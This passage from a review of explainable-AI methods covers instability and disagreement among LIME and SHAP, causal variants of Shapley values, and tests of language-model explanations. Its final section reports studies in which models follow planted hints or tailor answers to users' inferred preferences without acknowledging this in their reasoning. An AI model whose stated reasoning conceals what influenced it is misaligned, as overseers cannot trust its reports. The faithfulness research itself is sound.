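More perturbed samples also can't remove differences caused by the settings. One such setting is the reference values that LIME uses to replace the features it switches off. *GLIME* (2023) compared the top features under different references, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two top-three lists that share two features score 2/4 = 0.5. The average index stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples.

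KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, has similar problems. It usually samples coalitions and fills in the unknown features from a limited number of background rows from the data. In the bank's model, the SHAP value at an income of 51 is 1 minus the share of background rows with incomes above 50. With 100 random rows, that share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the SHAP value typically falls between 0.45 and 0.55. This hardly matters with only one feature, but in a larger model, errors of this size could easily reverse the order of two features whose true values are 0.30 and 0.28.

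Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much such errors matter on four datasets about income, credit and diabetes. For each model, they drew five different samples of 100 background rows, the number used in much of SHAP's official documentation. In one example, a neural network confidently rejects a loan applicant. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the most important features, while another ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The applicant would presumably try to change different things depending on the run.

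Disagreement between runs was widespread and persisted for confident predictions. It was easy to miss because the order of the top features could change while the attribution values stayed close. Hwang and colleagues found that, on the smaller datasets, retraining the model from a different random seed generally had more effect than rerunning SHAP, while the reverse held on the larger ones. They caution that their software didn't fully control the sampling of coalitions, so some of the variation between runs may not come from the background rows.

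*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background samples gave more consistent SHAP values and rankings, though it tested only one dataset and one model. It recommends using the whole training set if possible, but even small samples can take a long time to run. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases from a credit dataset once with 100 background rows. Summarising the data as a few typical rows using K-means clustering takes less computation. This made the runs more consistent, but the results could differ sharply from those with the full training data, so the method, like a fixed seed, can give the same wrong answer each time.

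A practitioner has to choose which population to use as the baseline before adding rows, because a larger sample doesn't resolve that choice. In the bank's model, an income of 51 has a SHAP value of +0.5 compared with the whole population, but 0 compared with only approved applicants, who all get a score of 1.

### How often different methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree.

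Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable. This is a more careful view than one might expect from the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues. The interviewees still expected the methods to support the same conclusions. Different top features counted as a disagreement for 21 interviewees, a different direction of influence for 19, a different order of the top features for 18, and a different order of features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score, for 16.

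Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. In the table below, T is the set of features in the top k of both explanations, a and b, and r and s are a feature's rank and sign in each. The last two measures use n features that the user selects, and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. The example compares one explanation (savings +0.5, duration −0.3, age +0.2) with another (savings +0.4, age +0.3, duration +0.1), using k = n = 3.

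| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | $\lvert T\rvert / k$ | 1 |
| Rank agreement | $\#\{i \in T : r_a(i) = r_b(i)\} / k$ | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | $\#\{i \in T : s_a(i) = s_b(i)\} / k$ | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | $\#\{i \in T : r_a(i) = r_b(i),\ s_a(i) = s_b(i)\} / k$ | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$ | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

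They applied these measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies the derivative for each feature by that feature's value. They used enough samples that further sampling barely changed the explanations, so random variation between runs can't account for much of the disagreement.

| Data | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
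| COMPAS, 7 features | Risk score of criminal defendants | 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| German Credit, 20 features | Credit risk | Generally stronger disagreement than on COMPAS |
| AG News, top 11 words | Topic of a news article | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs, divided into patches | Object in the picture | LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90 |
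| Photographs, single pixels | Object in the picture | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Some of these scores need to be compared with chance. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Two such lists always share at least three features, and two random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71. The methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement than on most other measures, but this is weak evidence that they agreed. The negative rank correlations are stronger evidence that they disagreed, because random rankings have an average correlation of zero.

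The methods also split into groups. On the COMPAS dataset, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly.

### Choosing between conflicting answers

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 other people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input.

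Of the reasons participants gave, 33% concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another 32% were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model does something unexpected. One participant used it more cautiously and noted that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, which might be a sign of biased data.

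Of the 19 participants who answered, 14 had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring fidelity. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 86% either relied on arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, but that is 12 people, so the exact percentage means little. However, respondents to the later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gave similar reasons for their choices, including popularity and ease of use.

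### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reply that the methods disagree because they answer different questions. They showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple model g, in practice a linear one, to the complicated model f around the input x₀:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\bigr]$$

Here ξ is the random change that a method makes to the input, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change. The methods differ only in their choice of ξ and ℓ.

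| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Normal noise, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Normal noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × Input | Scaling by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Single features, chosen at random | Outputs |
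| LIME | Random sets of features switched off, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The choice matters even for a linear model. For f(x) = 5x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), the three methods that add noise return the weights, 5 and 1. The other five, with zero as the reference, return each weight times its feature's value, 5 and 10. The two groups rank the two features in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Raising x₁ by 1 has five times the effect of raising x₂ by 1, but setting x₂ to zero lowers the score twice as much as setting x₁ to zero. This accounts well for the two groups of gradient methods that Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS.

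It can also explain conflicting signs. A SHAP value and a derivative can have opposite signs when nothing is wrong with the model or either method, as feature 2 did in the earlier model 3x₁ + 2x₂. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy contribute positively to a loan denial in one explanation and negatively in another, and concluded that only the first would justify trusting the model, but such a conflict doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong.

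Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least the distance between f and the closest simple model. In the bank's model, a flat line at 0 is perfect for incomes from 40 to 49 and wrong by 1 for everyone above 50. The theorem doesn't show that anyone would care about the second neighbourhood, but an experiment suggests that the problem arises in practice. On a neural network that predicts life expectancy, the methods that scale inputs or switch features off did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise.

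Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model exactly when the model is as simple as the explanation. For continuous features this favours methods that add noise, and for features with two values it favours LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. The participants who preferred LIME and SHAP for all tabular data were therefore using too broad a rule. COMPAS has both kinds of feature, such as age and whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, so neither group of methods suits the whole dataset. The principle also assumes that users want the weights. A user who wants each feature's contribution compared with zero needs 5 and 10 instead. Sarpong and Commey consider it "usually ill-posed" to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, but the question has an answer once the user says what they want to know, as with the faithfulness tests.

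More recent studies still find disagreement. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, on weather and credit data, and found that they sometimes differed on the direction or size of a feature's influence. It recommends treating agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. This is reasonable for methods that work differently, but agreement between plain gradients and SmoothGrad is weak evidence because both depend on how the model behaves in nearly the same neighbourhood of the input. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites work on chest X-rays in which the saliency method with the most repeatable maps on one network performed differently on another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP attributions can also differ between models with matching predictions.

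Random variation between runs can be mistaken for a real disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) ran KernelSHAP and LIME several times on the same 120 cases, before and after dividing numerical features into ranges. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of features more than dividing the features did. A practitioner comparing two methods should therefore first run each several times with the same background data. A difference between the methods is worth investigating only if it is larger than the differences between runs of the same method.

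## Causal readings of feature attributions

A patient with a high blood glucose reading gets a prediction of diabetes from a model, and SHAP gives glucose a large positive value. People could take this value to support three different claims:

- The high reading raised the model's prediction.
- High glucose raises the chance that the patient has diabetes.
- Lowering the reading would help the patient.

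The first claim is true. The second reverses cause and effect, because diabetes raises glucose. The third is false because the patient could lower the next reading by skipping breakfast, which would change the prediction but not the diabetes. The last two claims would still be false even if the SHAP value were faithful to the model, stable across similar patients and identical in every run.

### What each claim needs

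The claim about the prediction describes the model's behavior. Anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the glucose value, holding the other inputs fixed and running the model again. The tester only has to choose which glucose value to compare with.

The claim about diabetes is a world-level claim, and no number of extra predictions can test it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a simplified rule for the glucose reading that shows why:

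$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is random noise. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes. The rule implies that about 91% of patients with a reading of 149 have it. But if doctors raised everyone's reading to 149 with a sugar infusion, the share with diabetes would still be 15%. In the notation of causal inference, the 91% is E[Y | G = 149] and the 15% after the infusion is E[Y | do(G = 149)], where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. A model trained to predict Y learns the first quantity. To get the second, a researcher needs a randomised experiment, or observational data and defensible assumptions about which variables affect which.

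Whether acting on a feature would help also depends on whether people can change it, whether the action would change other features, and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Age, for example, contributes to heart disease, but people can't lower their age. The answer also depends on the goal. A loan applicant who closes an unused credit card may get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. The model-level claim and the conditions for useful recourse matter to an applicant who only wants the loan, while a bank that wants fewer defaults needs the world-level claim.

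Warnings against causal readings of feature attributions are easy to find. In *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) list unjustified causal interpretations among the common errors. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues warn against the tempting assumption that such tools show which features to manipulate. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. They write that papers rarely state these assumptions and that data satisfy them even more rarely.

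### A feature and its exact copy

The name "interventional SHAP" suggests that the method should settle causal questions. A small example shows what it does. The model is f = x₁, and a second feature, x₂, is always an exact copy of x₁. Both features have a mean of 0, and the input is (2, 2), so the prediction is 2 and the baseline is 0.

The two versions of SHAP differ only in where they draw the unknown feature's value from. Interventional SHAP uses the whole population, while conditional SHAP uses only people who share the known feature's value.

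| Known features | Interventional: average prediction | Conditional: average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Only the third row differs. Someone who learns that x₂ = 2 can infer that x₁ = 2, so the conditional average rises to 2. The interventional average does not use this inference, so it stays at 0. With interventional SHAP, x₁ adds 2 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are (2, 0). With conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 1).

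Conditional SHAP gives credit to x₂, which the model does not use, without breaking the dummy axiom. The axiom concerns the value function, and x₂ contributes to the conditional value function because it carries information about x₁.

The names vary between papers, which adds to the confusion. Interventional SHAP is also called marginal, and conditional SHAP observational.

### Which version is right

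Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a binary form of the same example to argue that the interventional version is correct. They distinguish a person's real features from the program's inputs, which are the numbers someone enters. The inputs cause the program's output, regardless of how the real features affect one another. Setting one input does not change the others, so the unknown inputs should keep their ordinary distribution. Their argument implies that SHAP should have been defined with interventional averages, which Lundberg and Lee had used only as an easier-to-compute approximation to the conditional averages in their definition.

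Janzing and colleagues state that their causal claim concerns only the program and not "any features in the real world outside the computer". The intervention in "interventional SHAP" is therefore a change to the model's input. In the example, (2, 0) means that changing x₁ changes the prediction and changing x₂ doesn't. This would be true even if x₂ were the real cause of the outcome and x₁ only a record of it.

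Their experiments add less than their argument. They repeatedly took four random features from smartphone movement data, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared each version of SHAP with each feature's weight times its distance from its mean. The interventional values were much closer to this product. But interventional SHAP computes exactly this product for a linear model, so the experiments show how much the two versions differ, not which is right.

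The usual objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs, which many faithfulness tests also do. To find the average output with only x₂ fixed at 2, interventional SHAP pairs x₂ = 2 with values of x₁ that never occur with it. This is harmless when f = x₁, but may not be for a more complicated model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional SHAP, which is true to the model, and conditional SHAP, which is true to the data, depends on the purpose. They support this with two experiments.

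In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional SHAP values, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in ranked order, and measured the fall in the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell far more with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, as they partly acknowledge. In a linear model, interventional SHAP ranks features by how much the log odds change when each is set to its average, and the experiment measured that same change. The experiment shows how much less an applicant could reduce the predicted risk by following the conditional ranking, which can include features that the model doesn't use. It doesn't show that any applicant became less likely to default.

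The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew the true causes. They trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did, and both did better than chance. Conditional SHAP can give some credit to a true cause that the Lasso dropped in favour of a correlated gene.

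An elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with interventional SHAP as the Lasso did with conditional SHAP. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

The phrase "true to the data" also overstates what conditional SHAP does. In the duplicate example, it returns (1, 1) whether x₁ causes the outcome, x₂ does or neither does. It shares credit among features that carry the same information, which is useful for listing candidates but doesn't identify which of them are causes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received. They point out that this could reveal when a model depends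 indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers had removed, although simpler correlation checks can too.

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about the model-level claim. Chen and colleagues are right that some users instead want to know what they can infer about the prediction from a feature's value, but that answer isn't a causal effect on the outcome either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

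### Conclusions about the world in published research

Researchers often have a better reason than practitioners to want conclusions about the real world, because they study customers or firms and use the model only as a tool. A review of 181 business papers found that 42.5% used model explanations to draw such conclusions. In leading journals, the share was 16.1%. These conclusions may be true, but the explanation alone doesn't support them.

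Simulated data allow a direct test, because whoever writes the simulation knows the true effects. The same research used 81 simulated datasets and scored explanations separately on the direction and strength of each effect. A manager deciding whether to raise or lower a price needs to know the direction, while one choosing between a price cut and an advertising campaign also needs to know the strength.

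Correlated features can spoil both, and the duplicate example shows how. Every model of the form w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ makes the same predictions on the data, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. These models belong to one Rashomon set, which is the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data while possibly using features differently. Their interventional SHAP values at (2, 2) are not alike at all:

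| Model | Prediction | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The strength assigned to x₂ ranges from nothing to the whole prediction, and its direction is reversed in the last model. Each of the four rows correctly describes its own model, but at most one can match the real effects, and the models' accuracy doesn't show which. Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but strong correlation has a similar result, because a model can shift weight from one feature to another with little loss of accuracy.

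An analyst can check for this problem by training several models that are about equally accurate and comparing their attributions. If the attributions for a feature differ, the data don't determine how much the feature matters, and a conclusion from any one model depends on which model the analyst happened to train. The check should use interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP gives (1, 1) for all four models in the table and would not reveal the problem.

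Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Any accurate model in the diabetes example would give a high glucose reading a positive attribution because glucose is an excellent predictor, but that doesn't make glucose a cause of diabetes in the example. Models can also agree on the attribution of a feature that isn't a cause if a hidden common cause drives both the feature and the outcome. Comparing models can therefore reveal that a conclusion depends on the choice of model, but it can't detect an error that all accurate models share.

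### Variants of SHAP that use causal knowledge

Several methods try to support causal readings by adding knowledge of how the features affect one another, which ordinary attributions lack. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the Shapley formula and the trained model but changes the value function. The value of a coalition of features becomes the average prediction after someone sets those features in the real world and lets the effects spread to the others.

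When x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, the attributions now depend on what causes them to match. If x₁ drives x₂, or a common cause drives both, then setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the attributions are (2, 0). If x₂ drives x₁, then setting x₂ to 2 also sets x₁ to 2, and the attributions are (1, 1). An asymmetric variant places causes before their effects and gives all the credit for an indirect effect to the root cause, so it returns (0, 2) when x₂ drives x₁. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between (1, 1) and (0, 2) may depend on the context.

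A model of bike rentals illustrates the benefit of causal Shapley values. In this example, the season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects rentals. If the model uses only temperature, it predicts the same number of rentals for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 degrees, and interventional SHAP gives both days the same explanation. Causal Shapley values can reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

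The same data and model can thus produce different attributions, depending on the causal structure the user supplies. A causal method should work this way, but it means the attributions depend partly on the user's assumptions. If the user draws the arrow between x₁ and x₂ in the wrong direction, the attributions will be wrong but look just as precise.

Another method, do-SHAP, can explain the real outcome as well as a model. It defines the value of a coalition S with values s as E[Y | do(S = s)], the average outcome if someone set those features for everyone. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, describe what it requires:

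- a causal graph, meaning a diagram of which variables directly affect which, including any hidden common causes;
- proof that the data and the graph together determine the effect of setting each coalition, which hidden common causes can prevent;
- a causal model, trained on the data to reproduce how each variable depends on its causes.

In return, the user gets one number per feature, as with ordinary SHAP. The numbers add up to the expected outcome with all the features set, minus the average outcome. A particular person's outcome also depends on chance, so it usually differs from the average by some other amount.

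Parafita and colleagues compare the versions on a small example about salaries. Age affects education and seniority, and education affects seniority. All the variables are yes-or-no, and the chance of a high salary is 0.1, plus 0.5 for people with more education and 0.3 for senior staff. For an older, educated, senior employee, the chance is 0.9 against an average of 0.39. Their equations imply the following shares of the difference:

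| Feature | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP | do-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Education | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Seniority | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Interventional SHAP gives age no credit, because age affects salary only through the other two features. Conditional SHAP gives age some credit, but it also treats education as information about age, even though education doesn't affect age. Do-SHAP is the only one of the three methods that follows the direction of the arrows in the graph.

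Even do-SHAP's 0.26 for education doesn't measure what more education would do. Under the same equations, giving an older employee more education raises the chance of a high salary from 0.205 to 0.855, an increase of 0.65. The attribution is smaller partly because it compares with the average employee, and partly because it averages over orders in which seniority is already fixed and education can no longer act through it. Anyone who has the causal model can compute the effect of the action directly, which is more useful for a decision than the attribution.

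The accuracy of do-SHAP values depends on the causal graph and on how well the causal model fits the data. In tests on simulated data, a linear causal model that fitted badly gave poor do-SHAP values. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is sensitive to errors in the graph. For a demonstration on real diabetes data, they drew the graph from common sense, and they ask readers not to treat the medical conclusions as rigorous.

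### When the outcome causes the features

In the breakfast example, do-SHAP applied to diabetes itself assigns zero to both glucose and carbohydrates, because neither causes diabetes there. This is correct but doesn't help someone who wants to know which measurements indicate the disease. Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley) for this purpose.

They address a problem with conditional Shapley values, which make a large breakfast look protective. Consider patients with a glucose reading of 133. By the rule above, a patient with a carbohydrate intake of 60 has about a 47% chance of diabetes, while one with an intake of 90 has less than a 1% chance, because the breakfast already explains the high reading. A high carbohydrate intake therefore gets a negative attribution. In their simulated data, a high body mass index also seemed to lower the risk of diabetes once the blood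 measurements were known. Statisticians call this collider bias. Holding fixed a variable that two others both affect creates an association between those two.

To avoid it, cc-Shapley observes the feature of interest but sets the others. The contribution of feature j in the context of a set S is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

and the method averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose reading cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get zero. Glucose keeps a positive value.

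This positive value means that glucose is informative about diabetes, but it doesn't show that lowering glucose would prevent the disease. Using the causal graph removes one kind of misleading association, but the remaining associations aren't necessarily causal effects. Because the method treats the feature of interest differently from its context, its attributions also lose the sum property.

Martin and Haufe object that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give carbohydrates a negative value. That value correctly describes the model, because an accurate model lowers its predicted risk when carbohydrate intake is higher and the glucose reading is the same. It is wrong only if read as a claim about how carbohydrates eaten at breakfast affect diabetes.

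Like do-SHAP, cc-Shapley needs a causal graph, and it assumes no hidden common causes. It also has to fit two new predictive models for each feature and context, which soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Algorithms can sometimes learn the graph from data. Martin and Haufe did this for 3,000 simulated systems with linear relationships and suitable noise, and Bucur (2025) lists an extension of causal Shapley values that uses a similar algorithm. But these algorithms replace knowledge of the graph with assumptions about the form of the relationships, which also need to be justified.

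### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Researchers usually can't draw a reliable causal graph at the start of a project, but an ordinary attribution may still help them decide what to investigate. The leukaemia experiment is a good example. A laboratory that can test only 50 of 1,000 genes will do better with a SHAP ranking than with a random selection, even if many of the highest-ranked genes have no effect. The evidence then comes from the laboratory tests, and each false lead uses up one test.

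This defence depends on someone running the test. A company that sees a large attribution for discounts could offer discounts to a random half of its customers and compare the two halves. If an experiment is impossible, a researcher can use observational data but has to name the likely common causes and adjust for them. Finding the same attribution in a second model does not test the causal claim, because that model learns from the same correlations.

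Attributions can also miss true causes. Interventional SHAP gave age a value of zero in the salary example, and a Lasso may drop a gene that matters because a correlated gene predicts just as well. A low attribution is therefore a poor reason to rule out a cause, and a list of candidates should include features strongly correlated with the top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues also did not compare SHAP with a ranking of genes by their correlation with the drug response. Beating a random order shows that attributions contain useful leads, but not that they contain more than a simpler statistic would.

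## Explanations of language models

SHAP and LIME can explain a language model that classifies text, such as a hate speech detector. When a language model writes free text, the explanation is often more text from the same model. This can be a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before its answer, or a self-explanation, which is the model's account of its answer, given alongside it.

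Readers expect a language model's explanation, like the explanations discussed earlier, to be faithful to the model, to hold for similar cases and to name real causes. Additivity doesn't apply, because there are no numbers to add. A chain of thought is output that the model computes word by word from numbers inside its network, taking its own earlier words as input. The text can therefore influence the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it, although it looks like a step-by-step record of the computation, which a list of SHAP values does not.

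### What practitioners want and get

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems. Their table of participants lists ten from industry and five from academia, though elsewhere they count nine and six. The interviews ran from December 2023 to September 2024.

The interviewees most wanted explanations that are faithful to the model and easy to understand. They usually wanted to justify predictions to users and clients, and several also wanted to debug models. All 15 used SHAP or LIME, but only four said their methods were sufficient for their goals. Some had no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation, much like many respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. Others found that an explanation clear to them meant little to a client, or that they couldn't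 judge explanations of medical texts without medical knowledge.

People from industry and academia had similar goals and used similar methods. They differed mainly in vocabulary, which was simpler and more uniform among practitioners than among researchers. Seven of the 15 people used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while others reserved "explainability" for the reasons behind a particular output and "interpretability" for the model's inner workings. The difference between the groups is tentative because only five or six of the people were academics.

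Most of the projects involved classification, so the dissatisfaction concerns SHAP and LIME rather than self-explanations, which models write themselves. The interviewees said SHAP and LIME need too much memory and computation for large language models, and Dhaini and colleagues expect practitioners to turn to other kinds of explanation. A self-explanation needs almost no extra computation and is easy to read, so it meets the demand for simplicity, but it is much less clear whether it is faithful.

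### Adding a hint

One way to test whether a model's reasoning reports what influenced its answer is to add an influence on purpose. *CRoS* (2026) uses a version of this test that takes open-ended questions the model answers correctly and adds a hint suggesting a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change. A second language model then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is the percentage of switched answers whose reasoning does so. For example, if 40 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence in ten of them, the score is 25%.

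Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models followed suggested answers without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues reported acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extends the test to 12 models with publicly available weights and reports rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

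These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. The percentages also depend on which text the reader sees. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

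By August 2026, researchers were testing less obvious influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or through a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

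Gema and colleagues then took the answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models did this less often when the preference came through a tool than in the user's message, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). They also did it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models, but for four of those, mainly because they more often adapted to the user's message without saying so.

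Some of the reasoning that doesn't mention the preference may be correct, because some answers would have matched the preference anyway. Each question had only two predefined sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the preference, depending on the condition. The share of matches was lowest for raw material from tools, where the models also mentioned the preference least. Coincidence could therefore explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all 77 points.

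### Editing the reasoning

The other common test changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps. They corrupted one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-9B, a small and fairly old model.

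| Task | Accuracy without edits | Wrong answers after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics problems had different kinds of edits from the other tasks, but this doesn't explain the pattern. When Jia and Mu made numerical edits to harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong.

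Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, but their evidence doesn't quite show this, because the model still has the question and the steps before the edit, and may recover the answer from them. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) finds that changing a single step rarely matters and attributes this to redundancy in the reasoning. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the text, though a changed answer is much better evidence that the model uses it.

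But text that affects the answer can still be a poor record of what produced that answer. Suppose a user writes that a professor favours answer B, and the model then writes three lines of arithmetic that end in B. If changing the last line changes the answer, the reasoning passes the edit test, but it fails the hint test because it never mentions the professor. The two tests conflict because they check different claims, which is also why the faithfulness tests for attributions conflict.

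Developers can train models to do better on a particular test, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the gains may not transfer to other measures. Users also cannot rely on correct answers as a sign of faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) reported no consistent link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right, although unfaithful answers tended to be more uncertain.

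### Predicting a model from its explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions from seven datasets. In one dataset, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for another patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. Five language models acted as observers, and each predicted the answer both with and without the explanation.

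The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain and Acc is the observers' accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for example, the score is 8/30, or about 27%.

Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores of 11% to 37%. Using the models' chains of thought instead of their self-explanations led to the same conclusion. The benefit ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 43% on diabetes.

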